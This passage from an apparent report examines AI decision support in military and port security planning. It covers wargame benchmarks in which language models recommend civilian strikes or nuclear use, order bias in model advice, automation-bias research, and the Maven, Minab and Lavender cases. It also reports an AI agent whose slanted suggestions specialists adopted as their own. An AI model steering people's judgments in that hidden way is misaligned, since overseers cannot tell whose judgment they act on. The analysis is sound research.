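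But half of the 30 actions on Drinkall's list were military strikes, and five of those were attacks on civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall accepts that this mix may have encouraged aggression. If every nation had used all its actions and chosen them at random, each simulation would have included about 42 strikes on civilian targets. All three models therefore avoided these strikes most of the time, but a tool that proposes even one attack on a refugee camp is still unacceptable to a commander.

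Expected deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets, such as power stations, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall assigned each type of target a fixed death toll based on three past attacks. The rise therefore shows that the models moved to more harmful types of target, but it doesn't predict how many people would die.

A missing option can distort the results too. An earlier CSIS benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), offered two possible responses in some scenarios and three in others. With two, no model recommended force to China, India or Russia more than half the time. With three, some models often recommended threatening force. In the nuclear benchmark, GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time when they had to choose between cooperating and refusing. When Jensen and colleagues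 added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions, so some of the apparent refusals may have been objections to having only two options.

Few studies compare language models with human experts. Lamparth and colleagues did, but they covered only one crisis, and their experts leaned towards an American point of view. The nuclear benchmark has no human comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would choose a nuclear option more or less often than ERNIE (8% of escalation answers) or GLM (23%). Experts might also disagree with one another as much as the models do.

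Language models go out of date quickly. Developers have replaced every model tested in Rivera's, Lamparth's, Shrivastava's and Drinkall's papers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 also have successors. Jensen's and Touchent's papers appeared in August 2026, but neither covers a model released since mid-2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a model bought today would perform.

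### Why the differences still matter to a buyer

Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. This holds even if the game is unrealistic. The three models faced the same scenario and list, so the list alone can't explain why one ordered nearly four times as many strikes on civilians as another. A ministry buying one of them should want to know why. The evidence supports a difference between Llama and Gemini, but GPT-4o's results were not clearly distinguishable from either.

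It is harder to tell whether a difference between models in one game will carry over to the buyer's own work. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation, but only 10 differed on arms control and none on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven.

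Results also vary between studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's English runs in which the two sides were level. The studies used different versions of the model, but their tasks differed far more. A buyer can use published comparisons to decide what to test, then run the candidates on its own problems, with the documents, instructions and software that its staff will use. It should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

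### A procedure for using the advice

The port's question about the last $4 million is a small example of how a planner can use a model's advice without relying on a single answer.

1. **Write down the facts and the options.** Every version of the question should include the same costs, estimates and limits. The staff should also let the model answer "neither" and say what it would do instead.
2. **Ask many times.** Five wordings, each with the options in both orders and each asked twice, make 20 queries. Each needs a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The staff should fix the wordings beforehand, or they may be tempted to keep rewriting until they get the answer they want.
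3. **Change a fact that ought to matter.** If the prompt says that network attacks are almost unknown, the model should move towards the scanners. If it doesn't, its advice probably isn't responding to the port's situation.
4. **Ask for the case against each option.** This should be a separate request for the scanners and for the backup, whichever the model recommended. A persuasive objection is only something to investigate, since the model can write one against any choice.
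5. **Check the facts elsewhere.** If an answer relies on a delivery date or a technical claim, someone should call the supplier or the port's engineer.
6. **Compare the advice with a simple rule.** One such rule is to spend the money on the least protected route. With the boats, sensors and training, the port prevents about 62% of the loss at sea, 49% on land and 15% through the network, so the rule picks the backup. If the model disagrees, the staff should look for a reason that they can verify.

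### When the answers split 12 to 8

Suppose the 20 queries produce 12 recommendations for the backup and 8 for the scanners. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model prefers the backup. If the queries are independent, the model's long-run rate of choosing the backup could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

The split shows how often the model recommends the backup, not a 60% chance that the backup is the better purchase. The 20 answers can't be counted like the votes of 20 experts, because they all come from the same training and the same description of the port. If the description overstates what the scanners can do, all 20 answers contain that error. Asking 2,000 times would measure how often the model recommends the backup more precisely, but would add no information about the port.

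The staff should next see whether the answers depend on the order of the options.

| Listed first | Chose backup | Chose scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 9 | 1 |
| Scanners | 3 | 7 |

The model chose whichever option came first in 16 of the 20 answers. Random choice would pick the first option 16 or more times less than 1% of the time. Someone who asked once, with the scanners listed first, would probably have received a confident case for buying them. The staff should not treat these answers as a recommendation and should go back to the intelligence on network and land attacks.

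A 20–0 split would be better evidence of a stable preference, but it would not show that the preference was right. Even with that split, the model might give the other answer as often as one time in six.

The eight answers for the scanners are worth reading even if the staff buy the backup. Suppose one answer includes a warning that a backup is useless if nobody has practised switching to it. The warning is true however few of the answers include it, and the port can add a drill to its training before it buys the backup.

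## Reviewing the recommendation

A person who reviews a tool's recommendation can make two opposite mistakes. One is *automation bias*, or following wrong advice that a check would have exposed. The other is *algorithm aversion*, or rejecting advice that is right. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the tool gave no warning. A port supervisor could show this bias by shutting a gate because of a false alarm she could have checked, or by seeing a man climb the fence and doing nothing because no alarm has sounded.

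Both mistakes have cost lives. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, which made people less likely to question the machine.

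In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification for a wrong one of their own. Aversion to the system may not fully explain the error. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending, so some of them may have misread the display rather than distrusted it.

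An order to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), whose case studies include Army and Navy air-defence incidents, therefore looks to training, design and procedures rather than to the individual operator's vigilance.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

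Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was right all varied at random. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

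The cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public, by either of the two sets of figures in the paper. In its summary tables, the public changed 23% of the answers on which they had received advice, and the cadets changed 14%. In its comparison of the different advisers, the rates are about half as high, at 11.6% and 6.5%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that the researchers divided the changes for each kind of adviser by all the rounds with advice, rather than by the rounds with that adviser. The public's rates of 12.1% with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice add up to 23.2%, which fits this explanation. The cadets' rates add up to 12.6%, a little short of 14%, so this may not be the whole explanation.

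The cadets also changed their answers more often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5% of answers, on the lower set of figures) than for one described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no clear difference to them. The matched public responded to neither the testing description nor the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. In the experiment the description was uninformative, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about as often as the other. A supplier's unsupported claim of thorough testing might sway such reviewers just as easily.

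To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). Both percentages are based on all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex.

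The adjustment for practice scores is important because people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance.

The paper reports almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in the two groups, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concludes that people discount correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. That conclusion looks doubtful. The cadets' figure is based on 229 "rejections" in 516 rounds, which seem to be all their easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI confirmed the first answer. About half the advice was right, so 229 rejections would mean that the cadets turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. It is more likely that many of them already had the right answer and kept it.

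The experiment is weak evidence of how officers would behave in a command post. The participants were students who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT's release between them may have changed people's willingness to follow an "AI", even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. The cadets also knew more about AI and came from one country, so the study can't show that military training made the difference.

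### What other experiments add

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults, which suggested that a little knowledge of AI increases reliance on it. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI changed about 20% of their answers. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The full sample, unlike the younger people matched with the cadets, also responded to what they were told about the adviser's testing. But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since about half the advice was right. The survey is also dated, because the public had hardly used language models when it was conducted.

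In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Here *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

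The result depended on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). One of the experiments shows the pattern with the same set-up and two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
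| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while those who are bad at it override good advice and accept bad advice.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that AI agents found and read. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measure the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, they found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, with very different technology.

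Serving personnel may instead trust a system's recommendations too little. *Black Box Warfare (2026)* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a system used to choose targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The Australian Army Research Centre also reports that, in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, participants did not always seem to give the tool's data any weight.

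These results needn't contradict the Patriot case. A participant who knows that researchers are watching and has time to think about civilians may be warier than a crew that has followed the same system for months. It is also hard to call wariness an error without knowing whether the recommended strike was right.

Many planning choices have no right answer against which to check a recommendation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent was randomly assigned one of two defensible options to favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.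 More than half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. A port director who lets an agent suggest how to weigh safety against delay could adopt its preferences in the same way, and nobody could prove that her weighting was wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers can miss some of a tool's errors and reject some of its sound recommendations, though organisations often assume that adding a reviewer will stop the errors. Suppose the port's tool makes 1,000 recommendations about containers, and 50 are wrong. The reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones, which is 20, so 30 pass. They also reject 2% of the 950 sound ones, so the port loses 19 sound recommendations.

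Review has cut the share of errors among the approved recommendations from 5% to about 3%, but the reviewers rejected nearly one good recommendation for every bad one they stopped. Counting both bad recommendations approved and good ones rejected, the port made 49 mistakes, compared with 50 if it had followed the tool every time. If the reviewers had rejected 4% of the good recommendations, the total would have been 68. A person can catch a fair share of a tool's errors and still make the overall result worse. Vaccaro's results show this pattern when the AI is the stronger partner.

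The count treats all mistakes as equal, but they seldom are. If accepting a wrong recommendation lets a bomb through and rejecting a correct one wastes an hour of the crew's time, a trade of 20 for 19 is well worth making. The port can also reduce the harm from rejections by sending the container to a second check instead of discarding the recommendation.

#### Deadlines

Speed makes careful review harder. A reviewer who has to deal with 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each.

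Researchers at the Wharton business school tested almost exactly that limit on the public. *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* (Romero, 2026) describes experiments in which 1,372 people solved logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Users followed wrong answers about three quarters of the time, according to *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece written after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a wrong answer instead of overriding it.

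Tripling the odds less than triples the probability. The port's reviewers normally let 60% of wrong recommendations pass, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Tripling that gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%. They would then catch 9 of 50 errors instead of 20. Logic puzzles differ from container checks, so the effect at the port could be smaller or larger.

The reviewer could instead spend five minutes on each of 96 recommendations and accept the rest without review. If errors are spread evenly, those 96 contain about five, and even if she catches four, she stops fewer errors than she would by rushing through everything. Selective review is better only if she picks the recommendations where errors are more likely or would do more harm.

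#### A tool that is rarely wrong

People can become worse at catching a tool's errors as the tool improves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new version of the port's tool is wrong only 5 times in 1,000, and the reviewers, who now expect good advice, catch one of those five errors. At 100 recommendations a day, they would catch one error every ten working days.

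| Conditions | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that pass | Sound ones rejected | All mistakes with review | All mistakes without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 | 50 |
| 30-second limit | 50 | 41 | 19 | 60 | 50 |
| Rarely wrong tool | 5 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 5 |

The port is safer with the better tool, because 4 wrong recommendations pass instead of 30. But if the reviewers still reject 2% of the sound ones, they lose 20 sound recommendations to stop one error. The review is then worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation does more than 20 times as much harm as a lost one. As the reviewers come to trust the tool, they will probably reject fewer sound recommendations too, and at some point the review will be a formality.

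The number of recommendations can also matter more than their quality. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems shape people's responses from how they increase the scale and speed of attacks. If the original tool makes 10,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, reviewers who miss errors at the same rate as before will let 300 through.

All these figures cover only what the reviewers see. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that shows a commander a single "best" target after software has filtered out the competing explanations. Even a commander who judges that target perfectly may never learn that a better option existed. More scepticism won't help, so the article proposes that doctrine should require systems to show alternatives or uncertainty for some decisions, even if that takes longer.

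### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to write down a judgment before seeing the advice, since seeing it early may do harm. In IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, the psychologist Valerio Capraro describes experiments with questions about small details in films, chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. Across the experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People also became less willing to decline when the advice appeared unrequested. The work awaits peer review, and the choice of questions makes the AI look far worse than it usually is. But a reviewer's doubt is useful information, and the port can preserve it by allowing "don't know" as an initial judgment.

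All the West Point participants gave a first judgment, but some still switched to wrong advice. In Herdağdelen's trial, specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when an agent leaned the other way. Recording first judgments is still valuable because the port can later compare them with the advice and the outcomes to find out whether it helps when reviewers change their minds.

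#### Error rates and planted errors

Telling reviewers how often the tool is wrong should help them decide when to check, but the evidence is mixed. The cadets responded to just a description of the adviser's testing, while Vaccaro's 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence in each answer. A measured error rate is different from the AI's own confidence, and it is most useful when it varies with conditions the reviewer can see. If the supervisor knows that the port's cameras misidentify 1 boat in 50 on clear days and 1 in 5 in fog, she can tell when to send someone to look, which she couldn't do from a single average.

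The port also needs to know how often its reviewers miss errors, which it can measure by planting known mistakes. Airports do this with X-ray screeners by adding pictures of weapons to images of real bags. If the reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Planting also makes errors common enough that reviewers keep looking for them, which should counter the complacency that Lyell and Coiera found.

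Planting errors has risks. Someone must remove every planted error before a crew acts on it, and the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. If the port plants 50 errors among 1,000 recommendations from a tool that makes only five, the tool will seem to make about ten times as many errors as it does, and reviewers may start to reject sound advice.

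#### Critics and explanations

An assigned critic's job is to argue against the recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. This finding favors a critic who checks facts over one who only objects.

If the critic also catches 40% of the wrong recommendations, independently of the first reviewer, 18 of the original 50 (36%) pass instead of 30. But if either person can reject a recommendation, the port rejects about 38 sound ones instead of 19. Two people who read the same screen will tend to miss the same errors, so the gain will be smaller unless the critic has another source, such as the shipper's telephone number.

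Explanations have a better reputation than the evidence supports. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. In their review, Romeo and Conti warn that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely.

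Both effects can occur at once. Suppose explanations lower the share of sound recommendations that the port's reviewers reject from 2% to 1%, but also lower the share of errors they catch from 40% to 30%. The reviewers then reject about 10 sound recommendations instead of 19, but miss 35 errors instead of 30. Total mistakes fall from 49 to about 45, and a survey would probably show that staff trust the tool more, but the port is less safe if missed errors do more harm than rejected sound recommendations. An explanation is safer when it points to something the reviewer can check. She can check "The declared weight is 4 tonnes above the weighbridge reading" at the weighbridge, but "This consignment matches a known smuggling pattern" gives her nothing specific to check.

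Dividing the work may help more than any of these. *AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI handling different parts of a task did better than people alone, and better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. This is again a correlation, and as of 2024 only three experiments had tested a fixed division. It does fit the finding that people help most where they are stronger than the AI. The port's tool could compare every manifest with past shipments, which no supervisor has time to do, while the supervisor questions drivers and inspects seals.

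#### Keeping the skill

A reviewer can catch errors only in work she still knows how to do. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop quick judgment through repeated practice, and that accepting a tool's answers deprives them of that practice. They draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz rather than on measurements of commanders' skill. Vaccaro and colleagues say their figures can't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, because the figures measure performance on the task at hand.

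The concern is still serious, because the value of review depends on the reviewer's skill. If supervisors slowly get worse at judging containers, they could go from improving on the tool's recommendations, as in the bird case, to making them worse, as in the hotel-review case. The tool's own accuracy figures would not show this decline, because the tool would not have changed.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to train officers to challenge a tool's output, and they want commands to keep a way of working without it. The port could hide the tool's scores from the supervisor on one shift in ten and have her choose the containers herself. A colleague could still watch the scores and step in if she passes over a container with an alarming one. Testing her each year on the same set of old cases with known outcomes, with and without the tool, would show whether her unaided judgment is getting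 worse. The port already plans to practise switching to its backup network, and that drill could include a few hours without any scores.

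## What happened when ranked target lists were used in war

The American and Israeli armed forces have used ranked lists of targets in large air campaigns. In both cases people had to approve the strikes.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to the images and video that its drones and satellites collect. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of the project. Image-recognition algorithms detect vehicles and other objects, and Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the data feeds on one screen.

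The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Military Times reports that these inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It also reports that the software classifies targets, recommends weapons, and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

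Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then review each target before a crew launches a weapon. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. This is consistent with Military Times' description, because a ranking can shape the outcome even when people approve every item, as with the port's containers.

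Maven became a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status in the Pentagon. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

The best-known claim for Maven is that it lets about 20 people do the work of more than 2,000. The claim comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study compares the targeting cell that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran with Maven in exercises with the much larger cell that supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Because it compares how much work each cell could handle, one in exercises and the other in a war, it doesn't show that the smaller cell would make as few mistakes.

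The accuracy figures in circulation are old. Military Times repeats Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do much better. The figures measure whether software can recognise an object in a picture, not whether it can tell who is inside a vehicle or what a building is used for.

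Shabibi describes a case from 2019 in which Maven seems to have recognized a vehicle correctly, but somebody still had to judge whether the people in it were hostile. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

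Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. Maven did not necessarily cause the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session.

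Counts of the dead differ. *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* (Brumfiel and Hurt, 2026) put the number at about 165 on 4 March. Two days later, NPR (2026) reported that more than 170 students and staff had been killed. An Iranian deputy justice minister and some UN statements gave 168, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. The lowest counts are the most recent, so they may reflect better identification of the victims, but none of these reports explains the differences.

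The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which carried out the attack, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American strike. He ordered an investigation in March, and it was still unpublished on 23 October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

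Most of what is known about the decisions inside Central Command therefore comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said they could share only some of what they knew. Many outlets have repeated their account, but that isn't independent confirmation. The evidence about the building is much stronger, because anyone can check the satellite images.

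#### An old record and a lost correction

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. In 2026 the main American intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. The Associated Press assessed that the school was in the same walled compound as the base but had been fenced off and converted more than a decade earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amnesty International dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and the school had its own website.

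An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Bloomberg mentions remarks about modifications, while the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, in *Problemi u Pentagonu*, says the analyst identified the building as a primary school. If Avaz is right, the military knew the building was a school more than six years before the strike but failed to copy that information to the main database. Avaz adds that the main database dates from the 1980s and that its replacement isn't fully in service.

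The age of the planners' images is also unclear. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the playground that was visible in the 2018 image. The planners' image may have been older than reported, or not detailed enough.

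#### From the list to the launch

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site in Maven with its old classification, and the site was then among the targets recommended for the first day, according to people involved in the investigation.

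A ranking by strategic importance estimates how much it would help to destroy a Guard naval facility. It can't show that the facility is now a school unless the software also checks the classification against other evidence. A better ranking formula would not have helped here, just as better weights wouldn't help the port if someone had entered the wrong building in its list of sites.

The site then passed the human reviews. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. The later reviewers could add little if all the reviewers relied on the same database entry, and the earlier approvals may have reassured them.

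Pentagon teams could have brought in different information. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up civilian-harm teams, which map the people and buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

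No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials blame both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning, so more staff alone might not have led to a review. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but it is unknown whether a review would have caught this particular error.

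Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why. The lack of a warning may have reassured them, which would be automation bias.

#### Who was at fault

Palantir denies that its software caused the error. The company told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because they had maintained the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, thought the missiles had gone to the coordinates they were given, though he has no inside knowledge of the strike.

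Even if all these statements are correct, the software could still have contributed to the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. Staff who wrongly believe that a tool checks the age of its data may stop checking it themselves, even if the tool works as its makers intended. The display could have prevented this misunderstanding by showing when an analyst last confirmed each record and the date of the latest image.

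There is no evidence that software ordered the strike. Cooper says people make the final decisions about what to attack and when, and retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision on Minab.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, Hindustan Times reports. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its findings, which are not binding, also cover a second strike, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

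### Time for each target

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten teams splitting the list would have about 14 minutes for each.

The reviewers of the opening strikes had more time than that, because they worked on the list over several days. If they had four days, ten teams working around the clock could have spent almost an hour on each target. The figures of 86 seconds and 14 minutes better describe a campaign that continues at the same pace, where staff must approve 1,000 new targets every day.

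Suppose it takes half an hour to compare old and new images of a site and search public sources for its current use. Central Command's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts. Working 12 hours a day, they could have checked 960 sites in four days, or nearly the whole list. After the cuts the team had one person, who could have checked 96 in the same time.

The half-hour and the four days are assumptions, and some sites would take far longer. Still, the figures suggest that speed alone didn't make it impossible to check every site. Even one person could have done a lot of useful checking by starting with the fixed sites that had the oldest records and were closest to civilian buildings. The Minab school would probably have been among the first sites checked.

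Maven could also have freed people for this work. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, they did much of the preparation in several minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to add more targets. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control when AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

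### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army used two systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to strike. Lavender ranks people by risk score and marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups.

Early reports did not clearly distinguish Gospel from Lavender. In December 2023, sources told the Guardian that systems such as Gospel had played a critical part in building lists of people whom the army could kill. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked the people, while Gospel marked buildings.

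Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army began to rely on its list after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target. The main check was that the target was a man, because Hamas's armed wing has no women. This check would miss a man marked by mistake because he had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone.

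The army denied relying on Lavender in this way. It said that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true if the written rules required a full examination but officers under pressure did less, in practice delegating the decision to the system.

Later reporting supports part of Abraham's account. His sources had said that, early in the war, the army accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on low-ranking fighters. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. The order doesn't confirm the 20-second reviews,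 and the public evidence for them is still mainly testimony. Abraham also reported that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing lists of junior militants to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure, so his account of the early weeks doesn't describe the whole war.

The errors in Gaza would also need a different remedy from the one in Minab. The American database contained a wrong fact about one place, which an up-to-date record would have corrected. Lavender's scores are estimates, so some would be wrong even if every record were accurate. If the army required a higher score, it would mark fewer people by mistake but miss more militants. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many innocent people to put at risk, and reviewers who see only the names above it can't judge whether it is too low.

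### What changed after Minab

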